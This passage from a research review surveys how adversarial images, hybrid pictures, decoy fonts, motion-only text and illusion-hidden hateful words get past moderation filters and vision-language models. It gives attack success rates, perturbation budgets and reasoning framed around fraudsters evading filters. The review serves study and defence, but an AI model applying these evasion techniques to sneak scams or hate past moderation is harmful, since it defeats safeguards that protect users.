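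In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, told them that exactly half were altered, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 had actually been altered, using four methods. Participants picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures, compared with 84% for the most conspicuous method. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, the rates for the four methods had to average 50%, however the pictures looked. The test can therefore rank the methods, but it can't show that people would take 68% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures for unaltered ones. Zhao and colleagues also describe their human study as small.

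In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) aimed to make such tests more rigorous. A study with few participants can easily miss a real difference, so they count altered pictures as imperceptible only if people's average rating of how modified the pictures look is within 0.2 points of the rating for real pictures. With 346 participants, they tested three methods that change colours and three that use image generators. All six failed to meet this standard, although they are supposed to produce natural-looking pictures.

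Fazlija and colleagues also list ways that online studies go wrong. Participants may click through without paying attention, misreport who they are or give the answers they think are socially acceptable. They also may not resemble the wider public. SCOOTER tests participants for colour blindness, because those who can't distinguish certain colours would make the altered pictures seem more convincing than they are.

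Priming, another bias on their list, matters particularly for research on filters. Somebody who has just read that half the pictures are altered will look at them much more closely than somebody scrolling through a feed. Sen and colleagues' participants could even switch back to the original, which ordinary viewers almost never have. Tests like these probably overstate what people would notice in everyday use.

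A forced-choice test can detect effects that participants are not aware of, because it makes them choose between fixed answers even when they have no idea. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, the photograph might show a vase of flowers, with one version altered so that a classifier would label it a cat and the other so that it would label it a truck. The researchers then asked which version was more cat-like.

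In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) describe their Google DeepMind team's experiments, in which people chose which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like, for example, a cat. Neither version looked anything like a cat, and participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Yet they chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when no colour value had moved by more than 2 steps out of 255. In one experiment, which had 389 participants and altered the two versions towards different wrong targets, people chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about roughly 5 to 7 percentage points more often, on average, than the 50% expected from guessing. Allowing larger changes produced larger effects. In another experiment, one version carried a mirror image of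 the other's alteration, so the two changes were equally large, and people still favoured the version that would fool the classifier.

A change that people don't consciously notice can still affect their decisions. The effect is small, though, and makes little difference to whether a message gets through, because people still clearly saw the picture's original subject.

Forced choice has its own weakness because the answers on offer can produce the result. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate how machines would label adversarial images, including some that resemble television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak and depended on details such as the choice of labels. With a short list of labels,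 a participant could make an educated guess from a picture's colours alone. When the researchers controlled for such details, agreement dropped to near chance.

Free transcription is a better test of whether a caption or recording still gets its message across. Participants write down what they read or hear without any suggested answers, as the online workers did for Carlini and colleagues. But people can guess a familiar phrase such as "Call 911", and paid workers may understand less than the intended audience. For example, a hired reader could transcribe "penguin" correctly without realising that it stood for QQ.

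### Can software stand in for readers?

Asking people to judge every one of several thousand variants takes too much time and money. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reader instead. Its system repeatedly rewrites harmful Chinese texts to get them past a moderation model. The reader model compares each rewrite with the original and scores how recognisable the harmful intent still is, from 0 to 1. A rewrite that scores at least 0.5 counts as readable.

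To check the score, people judged 438 rewrites that had passed moderation.

| Automatic score | People recognised the harmful intent | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 228 | 44 |
| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 |

People could recognise 228 of the 272 rewrites that the score classified as readable, a precision of 83.8%. Those 228 were 64.0% of the 356 rewrites that people could recognise, which is the score's recall.

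The precision is only slightly higher than that of a program that calls every rewrite readable, because people recognised the intent in 81.3% of all 438 rewrites. That program would also have been right far more often overall, at 81.3% against 60.7%. People still recognised the intent in 77% of the rewrites with low scores.

Jian and colleagues accept that the score cannot replace human judgment. They treat their results as a lower bound on how often evasion succeeds, since the score misses so many readable texts. That is plausible, but the score also wrongly counted 44 rewrites as readable, which raises the measured success rate. The human figures may also be too high. The judges had to decide whether each rewrite still conveyed the original intent, and if they already knew that intent, they could have recognised it more easily than a new reader would.

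Software may be more useful for predicting what people notice. Fazlija and colleagues also gave their pictures to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, which consistently flagged the altered ones for four of the six methods. They recommend it as a first check before a human study, although it would have missed the alterations made by the other two methods, which people did detect.

Using a model that resembles the filter to judge whether people can read a message is particularly risky, because a disguise that defeats the filter may also defeat the model. In an extreme case, most people could read the typographic messages that Yang and colleagues tested, but a program that read only the characters would have classified nearly all of them as unreadable.

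## How perceptual limits restrict the attacker

An evader tries to lower a filter's score for a picture without spoiling the picture for its audience. Gilmer and colleagues relate such attacks to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people target it. How far an evader can lower the score depends on which other features of the picture must stay the same.

### Two problems for the evader

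Let S(x) be the filter's score for a picture x. Researchers mostly study the problem in the left column below, but people who evade real filters more often face the one in the right column.

| | Staying near an original | Keeping the message |
|---|---|---|
| Make as low as possible | S(x) | S(x) |
| Condition | d(x, x₀) ≤ ε | H(x) = p for at least a share r of people |
| What the condition limits | The size of the change | The kind of change |

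On the left, x₀ is the original picture, d is a measure of distance such as L∞, and ε is the perceptual budget. On the right, p is the payload, and r might be 90% if the evader can accept losing one reader in ten.

A perturbation budget limits the size of a change, whether it brightens the sky or redraws a letter. A required reading rate instead lets the attacker drastically change the background, colours, typeface and camera angle, but not the few strokes that would turn "now" into "not".

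Unless the budget is large enough to change the message, the problem on the right allows every picture that the one on the left does and many more, so the lowest score the attacker can reach is at least as low, and may be much lower. Finding it is harder, though, because people can't check the thousands of variants a program might try. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that the broad definition of an adversarial input has been hard to work with because it relies on the true label, which for pictures means people's judgement. Researchers have usually allowed only small changes instead.

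*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) set up a contest between defenders and attackers. Defenders built models that had to label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers could submit any picture that unambiguously showed one or the other, and a single confident mistake broke a defence. A moderation service can also abstain by passing a picture to a human moderator, but only for as many pictures as its moderators can review.

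### Many small changes add up

A budget of 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, sounds very restrictive. A simple calculation shows why it often isn't. Suppose a filter multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An evader who knows the weights can lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one. If each of the n values moves by ε and the weights have an average size of m, the score falls by ε × m × n. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this formula to argue that having many inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable.

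A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. With an average weight of only 0.001 and a change of 8/255 per value, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Many classifiers convert scores into probabilities with a standard S-shaped curve. On this curve, a 4.7-point fall in the score can lower the estimated probability that a picture is forbidden from 91% to 9%.

People don't use these weights to see a picture, so the change looks like faint noise to them, if they notice it at all. Random noise of the same strength would hardly affect the filter, because the increases and decreases it caused in the score would mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.001, random noise would typically move the score by about 0.012, while the designed change would move it nearly 400 times as far.

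Suppose the evader can change only a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, like a sticker in one corner. The patch contains 7,500 values, so each would have to move by 4.7 ÷ (7,500 × 0.001), or about 0.63, to have the same effect. That is well over half the distance from black to white, which anyone would notice, and values near the middle of the range can't move that far. A tight budget therefore restricts an evader less than one might expect if the change can cover the whole picture, but much more if it has to fit into a small area.

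Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because they are designed to be easy to train. In one test, they changed the pixel values in pictures of handwritten digits by 0.25. A simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a neural network that had made under 2% errors on clean digits misclassified 89.4%. People could still read the altered digits easily because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink.

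### Success rates in 2026

The calculation assumes that the evader knows the weights and that any drop in the score counts as success. Recent experiments on vision-language models show how much more of the budget an evader needs when conditions are less favourable.

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered pictures so that Qwen3-VL, an open model whose internals they knew, would report a different object. They counted a full success only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was present. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a similar aim but attacked commercial models without knowing their internals. They counted a success if a judging model rated the description of the altered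 picture as similar enough to the description of the target.

| Budget | Known model | Unknown commercial models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | not reported |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 72% | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 80.0% |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the models, pictures and definitions of success differ, but an attacker who doesn't know the model seems to need about twice the budget, or somewhat more, to succeed about as often. At 4/255, an attack on the known model often worked, while attacks on the unknown ones nearly always failed.

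Many of the failures on the known model were partial successes. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed that the new object was present in 80.6% of the pictures, more than twice the rate of full success. Sometimes it blended the two scenes, describing, for example, the target's cat lying on the original picture's stone steps. Such a blend may still be enough to make a filter that has to recognise a forbidden object block the picture. A single language model scored all the answers, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings.

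Other studies report very different success rates against unknown models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that success rose steadily with the budget, but even at 16/255 it was at most 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini. Results also depend heavily on the test. At 16/255, an older method called M-Attack had a 42.1% success rate against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tests by Yuan, Mao and colleagues, but 9% in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), which used fewer pictures and a more lenient definition of success.

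### What uses up the budget

Making a model give a chosen wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tried both attacks on four open models, with full access to the part of each model that processes images. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Chosen answer, 13/255 | Chosen answer, 51/255 | Any wrong answer, 13/255 |
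|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2 | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Phi-3.5-Vision's answers barely moved towards the ones the attacker chose, even with four times the budget, but it was almost as easy to confuse as the other models. Some of the successes in the last column may be harmless differences in wording, because the test relied on a small language model to detect whether two one-sentence descriptions differed in meaning. Changes at the larger budgets are probably visible, since 51/255 is more than three times the budget at which participants in the test by Zhao, Li and colleagues spotted many of the altered pictures.

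In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found the same gap on commercial models. They altered photographs of ten celebrities by up to 8/255 so that models would identify each celebrity as each of the other nine. Across four models, 84% to 96% of the altered photographs kept the model from naming the right person, but only 22% to 54% made it name the intended one. At 4/255, the rate for the intended name was close to zero. They also found that nearly unchanged images could get past commercial restrictions that had blocked the originals.

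Someone evading a filter usually doesn't need a particular wrong answer. A fraudster succeeds if the filter takes a scam for a recipe or a football result, so the higher rates are closer to the fraudster's chances. They probably still overstate those chances, because some wrong answers don't help. Mistaking one weapon for another is an error, but a filter would still block the picture.

Among the open models that Yuan, Mao and colleagues tested, Gemma-3-27B was the hardest to redirect. Their attack succeeded on it 28.0% of the time at 16/255, compared with 57% to 87% on five others. Some of the 28.0% may be due to chance, since four much weaker methods scored 9% to 16% on Gemma and no more than 2% on the rest. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The success rate was 76.8% without extended reasoning and 74.0% with it for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and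 44.5% and 46.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that the attack affects how the model reads the image, before any reasoning begins.

An evader who can submit test pictures learns something about an unknown filter, but perhaps not much. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared attacks that never queried a commercial model with attacks that used 121 queries per picture, both with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

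| Model | No queries | 121 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

The attacker's success rate was thus only four to six percentage points lower without queries to the model. The rates are high because the model's description only had to be loosely similar to that of the target. When the researchers checked for three keywords from the target picture, just 22% of the descriptions from GPT-5, the most easily fooled of the three models, contained all three, even when the attacker could query it. The researchers also report weaker results at small budgets.

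An attacker may also have to use some of the budget to withstand compression and resizing, which alter the fine detail that a small change depends on. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar deliberately excluded this by giving the model each picture at exactly the resolution they had designed the picture for. They describe their budgets as what it takes to change the model's answer, not what a deployable attack would need. They argue that models had seemed safe below 4/255 partly because earlier attacks also had to work on other models or survive processing. In their video tests, full success reached 35.9% at a budget of 1/255, but it depended on the model sampling exactly the frames they had altered, and a service that sampled different frames would have used unaltered ones.

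Processing doesn't always undo a small change. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues report that their images stayed effective after common degradations, and that even a screenshot of one could mislead a reverse image search. They used larger budgets, usually 8/255, which may have helped the attack work even after processing removed part of the change.

Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise. In experiments with medicine packaging, the group had to raise the budget to 32/255, and even then the models often mentioned the original text in their answers. The group suspects this is because the models can read text. Small changes may therefore help an evader less when the content to be hidden is a caption than when it is a face.

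The group says that these changes can leave visible traces even at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, especially in high-resolution pictures, and that attentive users might spot them. In one example, three commercial models judged that an altered portrait and its original showed two different people. But when the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, all three correctly chose the altered one. A filter might therefore detect that a picture has been altered without recognising what it originally showed, although services rarely have the original for comparison.

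### Changes that people can see but don't mind

A picture can also change a lot and still look ordinary. A warm tint that shifts many colour values by 0.2 exceeds a budget of 8/255 by a factor of more than six, but people see tinted photographs on social networks all the time.

*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) describes a program that chose tints to fool an image classifier. The program adjusted colour curves like those in photo-editing software, so all pixels with the same value in a colour channel received the same new value. It could set only about 200 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the linear example. It couldn't spread a change thinly over unrelated pixels, and often had to make an obvious change.

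The tints fooled the classifier they were designed for in 88.7% of 1,000 photographs. The rate was about 30% to 36% against three other classifiers and 62.1% against AlexNet, an older design. Popular Instagram styles reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 95.1% to between 86% and 88%, while adversarial versions in the same styles reduced it to below 9%. All these classifiers are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing kinds of change.

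Zhao, Liu and Larson also compared the tints with small pixel changes that worked about equally well on unfamiliar classifiers. The tints survived compression and smoothing better, but conversion to greyscale weakened them more. A service could run a greyscale copy of each upload through its filter, but the copy would lack any colour information the filter normally uses.

To find out whether people would accept the altered pictures, the group asked online workers which of two they would rather share on social media. Workers preferred the new tints to those of an earlier method 60.1% of the time, but preferred them to two other methods, which made more localised changes, only about a third of the time. These answers rank the methods but don't show whether any of them would avoid suspicion. People noticed the changes from all three colour-changing methods that Fazlija and colleagues tested,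 which matters mainly to an evader who has to avoid suspicion.

Defenders can train a classifier to label altered pictures correctly. Zhao, Liu and Larson used small photographs of ten types of object to test whether training against one kind of change helps with another. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Small pixel changes | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
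| Ordinary pictures only | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Against small pixel changes | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% |
| Against colour changes | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% |

Each kind of training helped mainly against the kind of change it used, and both made the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. A service whose classifier had been trained only against changes within a tight limit would still have misclassified most of the tinted pictures.

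### When a filter ignores too much

Training against a larger budget covers more tints, borders and backgrounds, which can make a filter less likely to change its answer when people still read the same message. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed that it also creates a new weakness, because the filter can become too insensitive and keep its answer when people read a different message.

In the earlier example, brightening a handwritten 1 was a larger L2 change (5.6) than turning it into a 7 (2.8). A filter that ignores every change up to 3 will read that 7 as a 1, and may still misread the brightened digit. If its designers raise the limit to 6, it will read the brightened digit correctly but will also ignore many more changes that turn one digit into another.

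Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a different meaning for people, and suppose a filter ignores every change up to a fixed limit. If some change larger than ε* leaves the meaning the same, no single limit works. A filter with a limit below ε* is still vulnerable to that larger change, while one with a limit above ε* misses the smallest change that alters the meaning.

A better measure of distance would reduce the problem, but a perfect one is unattainable in practice. It would have to place every picture closer to all pictures with the same meaning than to any picture with a different meaning. Anyone who had such a measure could classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

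The researchers tested the argument on a classifier for handwritten digits. It had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a wrong answer, assuming the correct answer stayed the same. The researchers altered digits within that limit, partly with a program and partly by hand, so that people would see a different number. They then asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and untouched digits.

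The program's changes led people to agree on a new label for 37 of 100 digits, and the handmade changes did so for 44 of 50. The classifier still gave the original label to 96% of the program's pictures, so it agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade ones, about the same as random guessing. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered pictures that people now read as different digits.

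An evader could use the same weakness to get a forbidden message past a filter. Suppose a service allows a caption warning that a scheme will not double anyone's deposit. If a fraudster painted out only the "not", the message would become a scam, but a filter that had learned to ignore changes of that size would still treat it as a warning.

The researchers chose digits because no other image task had classifiers that could withstand large changes. They expect the same trade-off elsewhere once stronger defences exist, and show that the L2 change needed to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple can be no larger than that of noise people can't see. The trade-off should matter less for filters with very small L∞ budgets, since a change of 2/255 per value leaves a picture's subject clear to people. But in the tests on digits, even classifiers trained against changes below 0.1 per pixel did worse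 than an undefended classifier on digits altered to change their meaning.

Training the classifiers on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped them agree with people more often, because it taught them which changes don't matter. Classifiers trained to withstand large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than the undefended classifier did.

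## Images that people can read and machines miss

In the digit experiments, people saw a new number while the classifier's answer stayed the same. A fraudster trying to get a forbidden caption past a filter needs people to still read it correctly while the filter misreads or misses it. Researchers and designers have made several kinds of image that have this effect on recent models. Some hide a message in broad, soft shapes beneath fine detail.

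### Broad shapes and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how finely an image varies. Eight dark stripes alternating with eight light ones across a picture have a spatial frequency of 8 cycles per image. Any picture can be written as a sum of striped patterns with different frequencies, directions and strengths. The low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and the high ones carry edges, texture and thin lines.

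Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another:

H = I₁ × G₁ + I₂ × (1 − G₂)

H is the hybrid image, and I₁ and I₂ are the two originals, all expressed as frequencies instead of pixels. G₁ and G₂ give each frequency a weight, near 1 for low frequencies and near 0 for high ones. The first term therefore keeps the broad shapes of I₁, and the second keeps the fine detail of I₂. One hybrid made this way looks like a stern woman at reading distance and an angry man from a few metres away.

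The face changes because a distant picture takes up less of the viewer's field of view. A picture 20 cm wide spans about 28 degrees from 40 cm away, but only 2.9 degrees from 4 metres. Detail at 100 cycles per image therefore goes from 3.6 to 35 cycles per degree, and 35 is about the limit of normal eyesight. Shapes at 8 cycles per image reach only 2.8 cycles per degree and stay easy to see. Squinting can have a similar effect because it blurs the fine detail.

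People also have to work out which marks belong together. Broad, blurry shapes have no clear boundaries, so the visual system groups them into the simplest arrangement, and colour strongly affects the grouping. Oliva and colleagues used this to hide a blurred cheetah behind a sharply drawn tiger. They lined up the animals' eyes and mouths, and people looking from close up could hardly see the cheetah. When a hybrid of two pictures works well, viewers find it almost impossible to switch from one to the other by willpower and have to change their viewing distance.

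Anyone who uses a hybrid image to get a message past a filter risks hiding it from people too, because the better the fine detail hides the message, the fewer viewers will find it without a hint. Oliva and colleagues proposed hybrid lettering as a way to hide text from other people. Viewers could read their example within a metre of the screen but not from two metres away.

People may be better than machines at ignoring detail they don't need. They recognise letters through a band of spatial frequencies about one octave wide (the highest frequency in an octave is twice the lowest). In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023), 14 people and 76 neural networks sorted photographs into 16 categories, with noise added at one narrow band of frequencies at a time. The networks' band was two to four times as wide as the human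 one, so noise across a wider range of frequencies disturbed them. These networks only classified objects, though, and may differ from vision-language models that read text.

### A sharp decoy over a soft message

In July 2026, Eric Lu, who runs the font company Mixfont, published Decoy Font. Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) describes it as a hybrid image made of text. At each position, the thin, sharp outline of a letter from the decoy text lies over the soft, dark shape of a letter from the real message.

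*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecoyBench, 300 images made with the font, each with a different short English phrase in each of its two layers. The two phrases in an image had the same number of words and letters, and phrases averaged about 17 characters. Ten people wrote down whatever they could read, with no time limit and from any distance they liked. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also transcribed the images, once with a plain request for all the text and once with an explanation of how the two layers looked. Only perfect transcriptions counted as correct.

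| Reader | Decoy, 512 × 512 pixels | Message, 512 × 512 pixels | Decoy, 64 × 64 pixels | Message, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people's success rate at reading the shaded message was at least 95 percentage points higher than the models', for every model and set of instructions tested. At the smaller size, people led by at most 5 points, and some models did slightly better than people.

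An image 512 pixels wide can show up to 256 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one dark and one light pixel. At 64 pixels the limit is 32 cycles. Shrinking the picture therefore removed the thin outlines for people and models alike, but kept the shading. The models could evidently recognise the shaded letters, so the competing outlines probably caused their failure on the larger image.

The experiment does not quite prove this, because shrinking the image also made every letter smaller. İncidelen and colleagues did not test either layer alone. If the models had also failed on large, soft letters with no outlines over them, the size or softness of the letters would explain the failures better than competition between the layers.

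Explaining the layers to the models made them report a second text more often, but that text was rarely correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from reporting 1.09 texts per image to 1.99, yet it never transcribed the whole message. Sometimes a model got a few letters right and filled in the others with a plausible guess. More often it produced an unrelated phrase. A filter that made these errors could block a harmless picture because of words that weren't in it.

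In the small human test, two people read each image at both sizes, so reading the message at one size may have helped them read it at the other. All 300 images use English text in one style of one font. The 95-point gap is far too large for these weaknesses to explain, but its exact size might differ for other readers or styles.

The six models also did not include the most capable ones available, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable. According to the Polish news article *Tej czcionki AI nie odczyta. Droga sztuczna inteligencjo, tego nie musisz wiedzieć* (Chip.pl, 2026), Lu did try GPT-5.6 Sol on his own images, and models confidently mistook the outlines for the whole message.

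Models did better against a version of the font that people can download and type with. In this version, the outlines spell gibberish, which some chatbots treat as suspicious. Chip.pl reports that each outlined letter always goes with the same shaded one, and that a model can work out the pairs after a few attempts. It can then decode the outlines, which it reads well, as a simple cipher, so it may recover a message without getting better at seeing the shaded letters.

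### Hateful messages in ordinary scenes

A photograph can hide a message in the same way. Up close, a viewer sees a crowd in a street, but from a distance the light and dark clothing forms large letters. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to blend 62 hateful words and symbols into 30 kinds of scene, and tested whether filters could detect them.

Not all of the 1,860 pictures showed a readable message, so three members of the research team checked each one and decided by majority vote. They could immediately see a message from the team's list in 1,031 of the original pictures, which the team classed as high-visibility. They then looked at blurred and shrunken copies of the others and found a message in another 540, classed as low-visibility. The remaining 289 showed no complete message. The annotators agreed well, scoring 0.783 on a scale where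 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Some of the 1,571 pictures with a message are more useful than others to someone spreading hate. An ordinary viewer would probably scroll past a low-visibility picture without noticing the message, unless told to step back or squint. Even the figure of 1,031 may be too high, since the annotators knew which messages to look for.

The researchers tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. The best classifier flagged 24.5% of the hidden symbols and 20.9% of the hidden words. No vision-language model flagged more than 10.2% of either. The table gives the share of pictures that each of three systems flagged, including plain images of the same words and symbols.

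| Pictures | Q16, an open classifier | OpenAI's moderation classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 69.6% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Hidden words, high visibility | 23.4% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Hidden words, low visibility | 19.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain symbols | 84.6% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Hidden symbols, high visibility | 25.8% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Hidden symbols, low visibility | 19.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

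OpenAI's classifier missed nearly all the plain images too, so its low scores on the hidden ones are weak evidence about the effect of optical illusions. GPT-4o's results are much stronger evidence, because it flagged every plain image but very few hidden ones, even among those whose message the annotators had seen at once.

A model might also see a symbol and decide not to call it hateful. To check this, the researchers asked the models to name the hidden message, and gave them 260 pictures that hid only a digit from 0 to 9. The best model identified 9.5% of the digits. The models mostly described the scene, which suggests they had missed the larger pattern rather than just misjudged it.

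Blurring helped these filters, much as shrinking helped the models in DecoyBench. When the researchers blurred each picture and then increased its contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These rates are for hateful pictures only, so they don't show how many harmless ones the filters would flag after the same treatment.

All these models are now old, but the weakness has persisted in newer ones. In another test, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) showed leading models 112 images with hidden text, objects or illusions. The models got between 0% and 5.36% right, even when told to look for something hidden. DecoyBench found a similar failure in models from 2026.

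### Cut characters and overlaid words

Readers can also put damaged writing back together. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half and joining halves of different characters. They also used 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", and laid the second half of each word over the first in another colour. All the strokes were still there, but readers had to work out which ones belonged together.

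Ten people, all native readers of the script they saw, read every idiom and every English word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models on the idioms, scoring 5.2%, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, scoring about 20%.

Knowing the language must have helped the readers. A four-character idiom is a fixed expression, so someone who recognises two of the characters can often supply the others. Readers could not fill in a telephone number or an unfamiliar name this way, and a fraudster's message might contain both. The idioms were presumably in the models' training data too, but telling the models that the picture showed an idiom hardly raised their scores.

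The instructions may have made the English test harder for the models. One version described the halves of the word as "diagonally fused", though one half lay directly over the other. The researchers also asked the models to answer without explaining or thinking, which may have stopped them from working through the letters. Still, most models did better with the inaccurate hint than without it, and people needed no hint.

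The gap varied greatly from word to word. Models never recognised "hardware" or "checksum", but they recognised "keyboard" in 55.6% of attempts. People reported no real difference between the words that models recognised more often and those they recognised less often. An evader therefore couldn't tell by looking at a caption which words a filter would miss, and a filter that recognised only one or two words might still have enough to block the caption.

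The tests show that the gap between human and machine reading doesn't depend on laying sharp outlines over soft shading. Blurring these images doesn't help a machine read them, because the wrong halves are still joined in the blurred copy, and there is no obvious alternative. The tests don't show which writing system gives more protection, because the researchers damaged the Chinese and English text in different ways.

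### Messages that appear only in motion

Ghost Font, which Lu published shortly before Decoy Font, is a short video of moving dots. The dots inside the letters drift up while the others drift down. People automatically group things that move together, a tendency psychologists call common fate, so the letters stand out. When the video stops, the letters disappear among the other dots.

Mixfont's *Ghost Font* reports tests on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, both of which could write and run code. Lu expected that such a model might analyse the motion, so he put a faint, motionless decoy message into each video. Both models found the decoy but missed the real message, and they struggled until he told them exactly which technique to use. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent 19 minutes on its analysis and then reported a message that wasn't there.

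Journalists who tried the font soon afterwards got similar results. Financial Express' *What is the Ghost Font?* found that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all failed to read it. Foley (2026) concluded in *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* that the font worked for now.

Other people soon had more success. Financial Express quotes one user who got GPT-5.6 Sol to read a message by telling it which way the dots were moving, and another who wrote a program that measures the motion and passes the resulting shapes to OCR. Some users reported that GPT-5.6 wrote similar code and, without any hint, read messages they had made from a recording. Others claimed success when the model had found only the decoy. These reports are anecdotal, and people who failed had less reason to post, but the successes show that a machine can recover the message.

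An earlier demonstration of moving text had the same problem. A user in the forum discussion *The text disappears when you screenshot it* described giving three screenshots of the text to three models. GPT-5 used code to read the text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed wrong and Claude Opus 4.1 treated the message as a possible attack.

People do far better than models in controlled tests where models have to rely on looking. *Time Blindness* (2025) describes a set of videos whose content is visible only over time. People got 98% right, and every model scored zero. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like Ghost Font, with four-character strings in a field of drifting dots. Thirty people took part. There were six possible answers, so guessing would get 16.7% right. The table gives the share of correct answers for the strings, with and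 without the moving background.

| Viewer | With moving background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| AI agents using a web browser | 13.5–20.0% | 79.0–100% |
| Models given ten frames per second | 12.0–21.5% | 94.5–100% |

The models could read the letters when nothing else competed with them, as they could in the small DecoyBench images. The agents had to answer from screenshots and could not run a program to track the dots, so the test measures what these models perceive unaided. A service that wanted to check moving text could run a motion-tracking program on suspicious clips before any model processed them.

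The human score of 100% may also overstate how readable this kind of text is. Choosing one of six answers is easier than reading an unknown message, and Lu admits that Ghost Font is "pretty hard for humans to read". Some people who tried it saw only the decoy, and resizing the image could change which message they saw. Popular Science's *This font uses an optical illusion to hide from AI* adds that the font suits only very short messages, quickly becomes unpleasant to look at and is probably useless to people with visual disabilities. A customer who badly wanted the product might tolerate these problems, but someone who came across a scam while scrolling probably wouldn't.

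### CAPTCHAs and the life of a reading gap

For years, websites kept automated programs out with text CAPTCHAs, which showed distorted letters that people could read, until programs learned to read them too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe how designers then turned to object recognition and later to puzzles that take several steps of reasoning, as they continue to respond to better automated solvers. They argue that current models can extract most of what these puzzles display, too.

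The ZXX typeface had a similar history. The designer Sang Mun released it in 2013 to let people write text that OCR could not read. It camouflaged its letters with noise, crossed them out or surrounded them with false marks. Mixfont reports that ChatGPT 5.5, in its fastest mode, read a sample on the first attempt.

A CAPTCHA can also fail to keep programs out of a website even when people read it far better than programs do. If a program can read only one puzzle in ten but may try as often as it likes, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

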